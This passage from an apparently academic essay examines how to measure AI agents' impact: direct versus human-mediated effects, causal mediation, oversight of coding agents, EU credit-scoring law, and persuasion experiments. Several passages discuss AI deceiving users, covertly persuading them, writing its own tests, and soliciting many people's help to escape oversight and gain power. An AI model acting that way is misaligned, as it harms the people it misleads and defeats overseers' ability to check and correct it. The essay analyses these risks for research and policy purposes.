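A worst case is also insufficient by itself, and without stated conditions it has the same defect as absolute capability. It is most useful when reported with the mean and a description of what would have to happen for it to occur.

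### Whether the score still describes the agent

If a marketing department raises its forecast from one million conversations to three million, the adviser's expected impact triples even though the adviser has not changed. Two assessors who agree on every fact about an agent can also give it different scores because they disagree about its future users, yet it seems odd to call this a disagreement about the agent's power.

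Potential impact shares part of this oddity, since it also rises when a developer releases an agent to the public. Jackson and colleagues argue that risks in general emerge from how a model's capabilities interact with the people who use them and the weaknesses of their targets, rather than from the capabilities alone. Unlike potential impact, though, expected impact can change merely because somebody has learned something, even when the agent's circumstances stay the same. A life insurer's estimate of how long a customer will live can change in the same way. It is still an estimate about the customer, but it doesn't measure the customer's health. For the same reason, expected impact is better suited to deciding what to do about an agent than to defining its power.

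Assessors can limit the problem by publishing the factors separately, so that readers can see whether an adviser's score tripled because it became more persuasive or only because more people used it. Tests before release can estimate how often an agent, as configured, acts and succeeds in specified situations, but how often those situations arise depends on the deployment. Carro and colleagues similarly distinguish evaluations of capability from evaluations of impact, which measure a system's effects once people are using it.

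## Where direct impact ends and mediated impact begins

An agent's measured impact, whether potential, realized or expected, is usually larger if it includes what people do on the agent's advice. Some accounts leave these effects out by counting only direct impact. But "direct" has at least three meanings in work on AI agents, and an action can be direct in one sense but not in another.

### Three meanings of "direct"

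An agent's impact is usually called direct if no human comes between its output and the effect. Chan and colleagues connect this definition to research on automated decision-making, in which organizations use algorithms to make decisions or carry out policies without human intervention. Dung's slightly broader wording matters when agents work in teams. If a planning agent tells a second AI agent to delete a file, the planning agent's impact is direct under Chan and colleagues' definition, but arguably not under Dung's.

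Stein uses "direct impact" to divide tools into perception, reasoning and action. Tools for logging in to websites, running code and making phone calls are all action tools. A phone tool is an action tool even if the agent can only use it to persuade people, and so is a file editor whose user has to approve every edit.

"Direct" can also mean physical, as in the highest-scoring column of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy matrix and the top grade on Dung's scale.

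The three meanings agree about a driverless car and about a chatbot that only gives advice, but they disagree about much of what lies in between:

| Action | No human in between | Uses an action tool | Handles physical objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot recommends selling shares | No | No | No |
| An agent phones a shop and persuades the owner to close early | No | Yes | No |
| An agent edits a file after a developer approves the edit | No | Yes | No |
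| An agent sells shares through a broker's software, with nobody approving | Yes | Yes | No |
| A surgical robot makes a cut after a surgeon confirms it | No | Yes | Yes |
| A driverless car turns left | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For oversight, the most useful of these criteria is whether a person stands between the output and the effect, because that person may catch a mistake. The criterion applies equally well to software and machines. It has to apply to each effect separately, because a single action can have both direct and mediated impact. If an agent sells a large block of shares, the sale is direct, but if other investors notice the falling price and decide to sell too, their sales are mediated.

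### The missing column for software

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel introduce efficacy by contrasting a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute trades worth millions of dollars. But the adviser that executes trades fits none of the three environments in their matrix.

A stock market is not a simulation, because it deals in real money and the adviser's operator cannot reset it after a bad trade. It is not a mediated environment for this adviser, because the adviser sends its orders straight to other software. It is also not a physical environment, because shares are entries in a database.

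An adviser with intermediate impact would score E.2 in the simulated column, E.3 in the mediated column and E.4 in the physical column. Choosing the mediated column as a compromise would put it in the same column as the adviser that only recommends trades. If both had intermediate impact, they would tie at E.3, and the matrix would not show the contrast that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use to explain efficacy.

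The rows are supposed to reflect how much an agent can change within an environment, and an adviser with obedient clients might bring about exactly the same trades as one that places the orders itself. Putting the adviser that places orders in a higher row, on the grounds that it has more control over what happens, would separate the two, but it would use the rows to mark a distinction that the columns are meant to mark.

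Dung's scale has a similar gap. Video game AI ranks low on it because a game is a virtual environment. A market that exists only on computers is also virtual, but losing money in it is much worse than losing a game.

Adding a fourth column for real software would be the simplest fix, but it is unclear where that column should rank. By Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own criteria of persistence, reversibility and consequences for others, editing a private draft resembles acting in a simulation, while a completed cryptocurrency transfer may be harder to undo than moving a box. It may be better to grade actions directly on these properties, as Safin and Balta do when they separate reversible from committed changes. Stein likewise suggests that future work distinguish actions by duration, reversibility and consequences.

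The gap is becoming more important as developers build more tools for handling money. Stein counted 47 publicly available servers that let agents make payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. (A server, in this context, is a small program that offers an agent one or more tools.)

### How common action tools are

Stein's study is the main source of evidence on what share of agents' tools can change things rather than only read or analyze them. Stein searched GitHub and Smithery, a registry of agent tools, for servers that use the Model Context Protocol and found 73,338 candidates. Removing duplicates, projects that no GitHub user had starred and entries that were not working servers left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then labelled each tool as perception, reasoning or action. Fourteen human experts checked 100 tools each and agreed with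 81% of its labels.

To estimate use, Stein matched 3,854 of the servers, with 42,498 tools, to monthly downloads from NPM and PyPI, two registries from which developers install software. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use overall, and from 21% to 71% among tools released by registered companies. The increase came mainly from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. Action tools make up a larger share of downloads than of the catalogue, where they are 36% of published tools.

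These figures count each installation of a server as one use of every tool it offers. Suppose a calendar server has nine tools that change entries and one that reads them. A developer who installs it only to read the calendar adds nine uses of action tools and one of a perception tool. The registries record installations but not tool calls, so Stein could not correct for this. The data also leave out tools that run on remote servers and copies that companies store privately. Stein cautions that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out rather than what they use routinely.

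The design may also understate the rise because, for servers created before October 2025, Stein recorded only the tools on offer at the start of that month. If a server could only read data at first and gained editing tools later, its early downloads count partly as use of action tools. The true share in 2024 could therefore have been below 27%.

Stein's 65% also doesn't measure the share of agents' effects that occur without a human in between. The same file editor's impact is mediated if a developer approves each edit and direct otherwise. Stein attributes this difference to autonomy, which depends on how someone configures the agent, not to the tools. The study is still good evidence that developers increasingly want agents that can act.

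### Dividing one effect into two parts

When an agent both advises people and acts by itself, we might want to know how much of its impact is direct and how much is mediated. Statisticians have studied this problem in medicine, where a drug may affect a disease directly and also by changing what patients do. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) defines both kinds of effect for any cause, outcome and intermediate step.

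Suppose that a brokerage gives its clients an agent that recommends selling a certain share and can also sell it for them. Y is 1 if a client's shares get sold and 0 if they don't. Y₁ is the outcome with the agent and Y₀ the outcome without it, as in the definition of realized impact. Z₁ is what the client does with the agent, and Z₀ is what the same client would do without it. E stands for the average over clients. Pearl's three quantities are

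total effect = E[Y₁] − E[Y₀]

natural direct effect = E[Y(agent, Z₀)] − E[Y₀]

natural indirect effect = E[Y(no agent, Z₁)] − E[Y₀]

The natural direct effect is the change we would see if the agent were present but every client behaved as if the agent were absent. The natural indirect effect is the change we would see if the agent did nothing itself but every client behaved as if the agent had advised them.

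Now suppose that a client sells with probability 0.8 if the agent advises it and 0.3 if it doesn't. The agent itself sells the shares in 10% of the cases in which the client does not. The probability of a sale in each combination is:

| | Client behaves as if not advised | Client behaves as if advised |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent does not trade** | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| **Agent can trade** | 0.30 + (0.70 × 0.10) = 0.37 | 0.80 + (0.20 × 0.10) = 0.82 |

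The total effect is 0.82 − 0.30 = 0.52. The natural direct effect is 0.37 − 0.30 = 0.07, and the natural indirect effect is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. The two parts add up to 0.57, which is 0.05 more than the total.

The extra 0.05 comes from clients whose shares would have been sold through either route alone. If the advice never puts anyone off selling, half of all clients sell only when the agent advises it. If those clients had not sold, the agent would have sold for a tenth of them, or 5% of all clients. These sales count towards both effects, even though each client's shares can be sold only once. They count towards the direct effect because the agent's trading would produce them without the advice, and towards the indirect effect because the advice would produce them without the agent's trading.

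Pearl proves that the total always equals one part measured by adding a route to a situation without the agent, plus the other part measured by removing a route from the full system. In this example, there are two ways to do this:

- Adding the advice raises the probability of a sale by 0.50, and removing the agent's trading from the full system lowers it by 0.02. The sum is 0.52.
- Adding the agent's trading raises the probability by 0.07, and removing the advice from the full system lowers it by 0.45. The sum is again 0.52.

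In linear models, each route contributes the same amount whether or not the other is open, so the parts add up without this adjustment. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), the epidemiologists Robins and Greenland had already divided total effects into a "pure direct effect" and a "total indirect effect" in 1992. In this example, those effects are 0.07 and 0.45.

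A record of what happened with the full system would suggest the other division. In that record, the agent sells in 2% of cases and clients sell in 80%, of which 30 percentage points would have occurred anyway. If we classify each additional sale by how it came about, 0.02 of the total is direct and 0.50 is mediated. This is the natural way to record realized impact, but it doesn't show that the agent would have sold more if clients had ignored its advice.

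Pearl also defines a controlled direct effect, which holds the client's behavior fixed at one value for everyone. If the brokerage stopped all clients from selling, the agent's trading would raise the probability of a sale by 0.10. If it made all of them sell, the agent's trading would add nothing. The natural direct effect is the average of these figures, weighted by how clients behave without the agent: (0.70 × 0.10) + (0.30 × 0) = 0.07. The controlled effect therefore describes potential impact under an imposed condition rather than under clients' usual behavior.

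An experiment that gives the agent to some clients and not to others measures only the total effect. Nobody can observe the same client both with and without the agent, so separating the natural effects requires further assumptions. This is easier with software agents than with drugs. A brokerage could randomly assign clients to four versions of the agent, with and without advice and with and without permission to trade, to estimate every cell of the table. This would work only if the two functions did not interfere with each other. For instance, clients who knew that the agent could sell for them might not bother to sell themselves.

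### People who approve, supervise or get paid

It can be hard to tell whether a person really stands between an agent's output and its effect. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. They found at least four kinds of work: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it as it runs and reviewing the result. Twelve of the developers worked at the same large company, so the interviews show what kinds of oversight exist but not how common each is.

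Limits and plans influence what an agent does, but they don't make its impact mediated because they come before its output. A review held after the agent has changed the developer's own files leaves the effect on those files direct, but it can make the effect on customers mediated if it happens before they receive the software.

**When a person must approve every step**, the agent's impact is mediated, because nothing happens unless the person acts. Suppose a coding agent proposes changes to a live website and its user approves 90% of them. The agent's total effect is 0.9 changes per proposal. Pearl's natural direct effect is what would change if the agent could act but the user behaved as if there were no proposal to approve. His natural indirect effect is what would change if the user gave approval but there were no agent to carry it out. Both are zero, because neither the agent's action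 nor the approval has any effect without the other.

In a similar case from Pearl, a patient takes aspirin only if treated with a certain drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect on this patient, though it would have a controlled direct effect if a doctor made sure the patient took aspirin either way. The measures are still useful for such cases, but an assessor has to report the total effect alongside them.

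Knowing that an impact is mediated also gives us little information about how much difference the person makes. We can measure this difference by comparing the results with and without the approval step. In the website example, removing the step would raise the share of proposals that take effect from 90% to 100%, so the user prevents one proposed change in ten. Claude Code users who approved 97% of requests prevented a far smaller share, at least by refusing them.

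A developer's approval may be less informative than it looks. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers had difficulty reviewing code that agents wrote, and that some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. In those cases, the developer still approves the code, but the decision depends largely on the tests. The approval adds even less protection if the agent also wrote the tests.

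When a person has switched approval off, the agent's impact is direct, even though the person chose this setting, because that choice came before the agent's output rather than between the output and the effect. If earlier choices counted as mediation, no agent would have direct impact, since somebody always installs and starts it. The impact is direct only for effects that the setting covers. If a colleague still has to approve each software release, the agent's effects on customers remain mediated.

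When a supervisor is on the loop, the agent's impact is direct by Baum and Laux's test unless the supervisor steps in. If a trading agent places 100 orders and its supervisor cancels five, the other 95 have direct impact.

This test gives a less natural result when the supervisor has plenty of time. Suppose an agent announces each order and waits three days for an objection, and a conscientious supervisor studies every announcement. The orders still go through by default, so their impact is direct, even though the supervisor exercises the same judgment as someone who approves each order. If another supervisor has to approve each order but does so without reading it, the orders' impact is mediated. The test depends on what happens by default, which is a poor guide to how carefully anyone is checking.

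Suppose an agent uses a website to hire a courier for $40 to deliver a parcel. The payment is a direct impact because no human has to act before the money moves, but the delivery is mediated because the courier has to carry the parcel.

The courier's role differs from that of a client who takes financial advice. The adviser has an effect by influencing what the client wants to do, while the agent that hires the courier buys labor, which may be more reliable than a machine. If couriers complete 98% of the jobs they are paid for and a delivery robot completes 90%, the agent has more dependable control over parcels through the couriers, even though only its impact through the robot is direct.

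### The SCHUFA ruling

European data protection law makes a similar distinction between automated decisions and decisions that people make with automated help. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *Explaining automated decision-making*, Rijo (2026) describes such a decision as one without "meaningful human involvement" and connects the article with an €825 million fine for Uber. Requiring "meaningful" involvement is stricter than Baum and Laux's test, which counts even a purely routine sign-off as human involvement.

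The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about credit scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The scores came from SCHUFA, a German company that predicts how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it would not disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

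The CJEU rejected that argument, which resembles the claim that an agent with only mediated impact has no efficacy. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The CJEU concluded that the score played a "determining role" and significantly affected the applicant.

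The Court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then have no duty to explain its scoring under the rules on automated decisions. The bank might have that duty, but it generally would not have the information. Applicants would therefore lose their protection because two companies had divided the work between them.

Under the ruling, what matters is how much the party acting on the output relies on it, rather than whether anybody stands between the output and the effect. The ruling applies whether a bank employee reads the score or a program compares it with a threshold, and the judgment does not specify which happened in OQ's case. The score counted as an automated decision either way, but its impact was direct, with no human in between, if a program used it and mediated if an employee did.

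"Draws strongly" has no numerical threshold. Comparing refusal rates after low and high scores is a better test of a "determining role" than the refusal rate after low scores alone, which can be high even when the score has little influence. Suppose one bank refuses 95% of applicants with low scores and 5% of those with high scores, while another refuses 95% and 90%. If the applicants are otherwise alike, a low score raises the chance of refusal by 90 percentage points at the first bank but by only 5 at the second. This difference corresponds to Pearl's total effect.

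The ruling is weaker support for a general definition of efficacy. The CJEU was interpreting a law that protects the people decisions are about, and it chose a broad reading partly to prevent companies from avoiding that law. An AI system that ranks job applicants for a manager who nearly always follows the ranking would be a close parallel. A chatbot whose user follows its advice about their own savings would not be one, because the user is deciding for themselves.

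Later rulings have mostly concerned what companies must explain. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes a CJEU judgment of February 2025 about an Austrian customer. She was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough.

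Germany's Federal Court of Justice was due to rule on 21 October 2026 in four cases about how much SCHUFA must disclose (Janal, 2026, *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*). *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the court rejected SCHUFA's general claim of trade secrecy and sent the cases back to Dresden to be reheard.

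Section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, a new provision on scoring, took effect on 20 November. In the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), the German data protection authorities interpret it as an exception to the ban in Article 22. Scoring outside Article 22 does not need the exception but, like any other use of personal data, still needs a legal basis. The rules a German credit agency has to follow therefore still depend partly on how strongly lenders rely on its scores.

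## Whether effects that pass through people should count

A client who sells shares because an AI system recommended it could have kept them. This is the main reason for leaving mediated effects out of an agent's efficacy. The argument runs:

- If a person freely decides to do something, the effects belong to that person and not to whoever influenced the decision.
- People who act on an AI system's output decide freely.
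- Therefore, the effects of their actions do not belong to the system.

If this is right, a system that only gives advice has no efficacy, however many people follow the advice. The argument also depends on the unstated assumption that efficacy covers only effects that belong to the agent in this sense, and this assumption matters as much as the stated premises.

### Free decisions in the law

The best-known defense of the claim about free decisions is *Causation in the Law* (second edition, 1985), by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. In one of their examples, someone throws a lighted cigarette into bracken and starts a small fire. As the flames are about to die out, a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré hold that the stranger caused the forest fire and the smoker did not, even though the forest would have survived without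 the cigarette. If an ordinary breeze had revived the flames instead, they would still count the smoker as the cause.

A later act breaks the causal connection, in their view, only if it is free, deliberate and informed. This leaves several exceptions:

- **Deception.** If a swindler convinces a pensioner that a worthless bond is safe, the pensioner signs the form but the swindler causes the loss.
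- **Pressure.** A cashier who hands over money at gunpoint does not break the connection between the robber and the bank's loss.
- **Ignorance.** A nurse who gives an injection without knowing that someone has poisoned it does not take over responsibility for the death from the poisoner.

Hart and Honoré also recognize that one person can induce another to act by giving them reasons. Someone who talks a friend into burning down a barn has not caused the fire in their central sense, because the friend acted voluntarily, but may still be responsible for it. An AI adviser is more like this person than like the smoker, who had no influence on the stranger's decision. So even under the account that best supports excluding mediated effects, the adviser has some connection to what its clients do.

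Their account also addresses a question that efficacy does not raise. Courts have to select, from the many conditions necessary for a harm, the one for which somebody should answer. Hart and Honoré do not deny that the cigarette made a difference. If efficacy is a power to affect the environment, it depends on that difference, and a regulator can estimate how many people sold shares because of a chatbot without deciding who was responsible for the sales. The claim about free decisions could be entirely correct in law without showing that advice has no effects.

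### Whom people regard as the cause

Hart and Honoré appealed to common sense, and psychologists can test what common sense implies about AI. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado had people in the UK and the US read short stories about a theft from a fictional bank. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how far each party caused the losses, how much blame it deserved, and how likely the losses would have been without it.

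In one experiment, with 160 participants, an AI system gives an instruction and a man called Henry Brown hacks the accounts. Half of the participants, roughly, read that the AI told Brown to make money by breaking into accounts at the bank. The others read that it told him only to "generate money quickly" and that hacking was his own idea. The average ratings were:

| | Brown, explicit order | AI, explicit order | Brown, vague order | AI, vague order |
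|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of the losses | 84 | 56 | 93 | 27 |
| Blame | 87 | 57 | 94 | 26 |
| Likelihood of the losses without this party | 29 | 31 | 23 | 46 |

Nobody threatens or deceives Brown in either version, yet the AI's causal rating is 56 when it names the crime and 27 when it doesn't. Both ratings should be close to zero if Brown's free decision transferred the whole effect to him. They fit the weaker principle that a free decision reduces the causal role of whoever prompted it, and reduces it more when the person has more left to decide.

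After an explicit order, participants thought the losses were about equally unlikely without Brown and without the AI, yet they rated Brown 28 points higher as a cause. So their idea of a cause includes more than making a difference. Carro and Lagnado suggest that the causal ratings depend partly on how autonomous each party seems, since people may see a human as free to refuse an order and an AI as a tool. The likelihood ratings are more relevant to measuring efficacy, and by those the AI mattered about as much as Brown, who did the hacking.

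Participants gave similar ratings for cause and blame in this experiment, but they distinguished the two when Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, with Brown ordering the theft and the AI carrying it out. The AI then scored 62 for cause and 47 for blame, while Brown scored 82 and 87. People can therefore think a system had a large effect without finding it equally blameworthy, and showing that a user deserves the blame for following bad advice does not show that the advice had no effect.

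The experiments are only moderately strong evidence about advice in general. All the stories concern the same crime, and most advice isn't about crimes. Participants disagreed a good deal, with a standard deviation of 34 points for the AI's causal rating after an explicit order. The wording may also have exaggerated the contrast between the orders, because only the story with the explicit order calls the AI "rogue".

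A further experiment replaced the human intermediary with software. A user asked for money, a language model planned the theft, and a separate agentic tool carried it out. The planning model scored 69 for cause and the tool 78, while the AI that ordered Brown to commit the theft scored 56. The planning model's higher score may mean that a human intermediary reduces causal ratings more than a software one, but other differences between the stories could also explain it.

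### Do users decide freely?

Hart and Honoré's standard requires a decision to be informed as well as unforced. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) draws a similar line between persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. A client who checks an adviser's reasons and agrees with them decides freely. If the client instead sells because the adviser invented a bankruptcy, the exclusion argument fails, because it depends on the decision being free.

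AI systems can deceive people. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments in which 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, and arguing against the conspiracy was not consistently more persuasive than arguing for it. Participants also placed more trust in AI after a conversation that promoted the conspiracy.

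Instructing the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. When a model did promote a conspiracy, correcting it afterwards reversed the effect. People were also more selective about what they passed on. Conversations that argued against a conspiracy had a large effect on the mock social media posts people wrote, while those that argued for it had little.

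Users may be badly informed even when nobody has set out to deceive them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) checked the facts in thousands of conversations about British politics. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were as closely associated as true ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. People can therefore act on false information while feeling unusually well informed.

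Users sometimes don't know whose interests a system serves. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep, using either a search engine or an AI agent, without telling them that a fifth of the products were sponsored. A reader who picked a sponsored book was not forced to, but lacked a fact that many people would want to know before taking a recommendation.

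The evidence on whether disclosure solves this is mixed. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosures on 60 British policy issues, chosen because AI had been persuasive on them before. Telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect on every issue, by an estimated 2 points or more. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, found no such reduction when people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. The chatbot's influence was just as strong when the experimenters presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest. Human advisers with a financial incentive also steered people, but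 less effectively.

Greubel and colleagues' experiment complicates the claim that users decide freely, because choosing the worse fund was a mistake on any reasonable view. Nobody forced the participants, and they could have compared the funds themselves. Whether they were "informed" depends on whether the word means having the relevant facts available or understanding them.

The claim is therefore true of only some users and cannot justify excluding all mediated effects. An assessor could exclude only the effects of well-informed decisions, but would then have to judge the quality of every decision, which is much harder than estimating how many people acted. This exclusion would also make efficacy a strange measure of power. If an honest adviser and a dishonest one each led 1,000 clients to sell, only the dishonest one would be counted as having any efficacy, even though both moved the market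 equally. The measure might still be useful for assessing wrongdoing.

### People can stop helping

Dung gives a reason for separating direct from mediated effects that doesn't depend on whom the effects belong to. One fear about advanced AI is that a system might accumulate resources until it could disempower humanity. If a system relies on people to affect the world, they can limit what it does by withdrawing their help when they notice it acting against their interests. Low efficacy therefore appears to rule out scenarios in which a system escapes human oversight and gathers power by itself.

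This is a good argument for recording how an effect comes about. Clients can ignore an adviser that starts recommending ruinous trades, but someone has to intervene to stop an agent that places the orders itself. The ability to ignore a system protects against harm only if people notice the problem and want to stop it. Dung concedes that people may not notice because the system deceives them, or may not want to stop it because they are deliberately using the system to suppress or kill others. Dung adds that a system without efficacy could find ways to gain it over time.

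Having many users weakens the protection further. Suppose a system asks 1,000 people for the same harmful favor, and each has an independent 99% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them refuse is about 0.004%, so if one helper is enough, the system will almost certainly find one. An operator can still switch the system off without consulting its users, unless copies of the model are running on other people's computers.

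People may refuse to follow an AI agent's advice, which makes its mediated effects less likely, so estimates of expected impact should account for refusal. The possibility of refusal doesn't reduce the effects of advice that people have already followed. An agent's dependence on human help is worth reporting for safety reasons, but it doesn't mean the agent's mediated impact is zero.

### Performative power

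The case for including mediated effects starts from the fact that AI outputs change what people do. People's average behavior is often predictable, even though individuals may be free and hard to predict. A supermarket that moves a brand of coffee to eye level can predict that more customers will buy it, but not which ones. An AI system can produce such changes at a scale no human adviser could match, because it can talk to millions of people at once.

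Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, turned this idea into a measure. They were interested in competition law, where regulators have difficulty defining the markets in which digital platforms compete. Performative power is a firm's ability to change the behavior of the people who use its algorithmic system:

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

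U is the set of participants, and |U| is their number. F is the set of actions open to the firm, such as different ways to rank videos. For each participant u, z(u) is a current fact about them, such as how long they watch a certain kind of video, and z_f(u) is what that fact would be if the firm took action f. The function dist measures how far apart the two are, and E averages over chance. The sum runs over all participants. "Sup" is the largest result that any available action could produce, or the limit if no action reaches it.

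Suppose an AI adviser could make only three recommendations. Advice to buy bonds would change the average client's trades by £20, advice to buy gold by £35, and advice to sell shares by £100. The adviser's performative power is then £100 per client, even if it never recommends selling shares. Performative power is therefore a measure of potential impact through people. The definition does not depend on whether the clients decide freely.

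Since the formula uses distances, opposite changes do not cancel out. If a recommendation led half the clients to sell £100 more than they otherwise would have and the other half to sell £100 less, the formula would count an average change of £100. This is consistent with treating efficacy as a power to affect the environment in any direction.

A practical advantage of performative power is that measuring the effect of any single action gives a lower bound on it. If an experiment shows that one recommendation shifts trades by £35 on average, performative power is at least £35, whatever the untested recommendations might do. Hardt and colleagues propose getting such a bound from existing studies of how an item's position on a screen affects what people click. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the field, discusses the concept's potential use in antitrust investigations.

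Competition reduces performative power, because people who dislike one service can use another. In a simple model, Hardt and colleagues show that a monopoly that tailors its decisions to individual users has the most power, while two firms that offer perfect substitutes can have none. An AI adviser should likewise have less power over clients who routinely ask a second chatbot, at least if the two don't make the same mistakes.

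A supporter of exclusion could object that counting effects through people gives efficacy to almost everything. A thermometer outside a window, for example, changes how a household dresses. Performative power suggests an answer, because it compares the different actions open to a system. A working thermometer can give only one reading at any temperature, so it cannot steer anyone. An adviser can choose among many recommendations, and its clients' behavior depends on which one it makes. The lender in the SCHUFA case was free to ignore the score, but a different score would usually have led to a different decision.

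The measure needs some changes before it can serve as a definition of efficacy:

- It is an average per person, so an adviser with 1,000 clients and one with a million could have equal performative power. Multiplying by the number of clients gives totals of £100,000 and £100 million in the example.
- It depends on which actions the assessor includes in F. An adviser that may lie has more options than one that may not, so the set needs the same explicit conditions as any other claim about potential impact.
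- An average can hide a severe effect on a few people. If a chatbot talked one user in a million into a violent crime, the average would barely change.

### How much persuasion gets through

The size of mediated effects is an empirical matter, and the best evidence comes from experiments on persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with a persuader that lasted a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They did not know whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. The table gives each human group's effect relative to the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved people:

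| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition and helped choose the issues. The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it delivers. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

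Because a change in attitude may not lead to action, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether people would give away real money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. An AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity raised it by 6.6 pence. This is good evidence that an AI system with no tools can predictably get people to give money, although the stakes were tiny.

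When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of 10 months after the conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later. The realized impact of a conversation therefore depends heavily on when it is measured, and an effect on an immediate decision may matter more than one on a distant vote.

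A field experiment suggests that chatbots persuade people much less in everyday use than in these conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups that each used a chatbot for eight weeks. The first group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject arose naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

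The open conversation concentrated on the policy, while the covert chatbot had to wait for users to bring it up, so the two differed in the amount of argument as well as in openness. The comparison therefore does not show that hidden persuasion is inherently weak. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla stress that chatbots cannot force people into persuasive conversations, and conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. This gives some support to the idea that users retain control, but they do so mainly by choosing what to talk about, not by resisting arguments once they hear them.

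The distinction between potential and expected impact reconciles the two results. A chatbot could change a willing listener's opinion a lot, but a typical user rarely gives it the chance. Small average effects can still add up. If a 1-point shift held across 10 million users, it would change the answers of about 100,000 people, far more than any team of canvassers could change in the same time.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) finds no evidence of such effects outside experiments, even though every political campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology. This is evidence against very large effects, which somebody would probably have noticed. It is weaker evidence against small ones, because a shift of a point or two is hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in opinion without a control group.

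### Good advice that people cannot use

In persuasion, the AI system only has to change someone's mind. When people need its help with a difficult task, they have to describe the problem properly, recognize the right answer and act on it, and they can fail at any of these steps.

The randomized study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) shows how much accuracy can be lost when people use a model's advice. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some could consult one of three language models from 2024, and a control group used whatever sources they normally would. Working alone, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than the control group.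 Users often left out important details and did not always adopt the models' correct suggestions.

The models in that study performed excellently by themselves, but their average benefit, measured as the difference from a baseline, was zero. This is a problem for anyone who infers mediated impact from a model's test scores. It isn't a reason to exclude mediated effects, because researchers could discover the lack of benefit only by measuring those effects.

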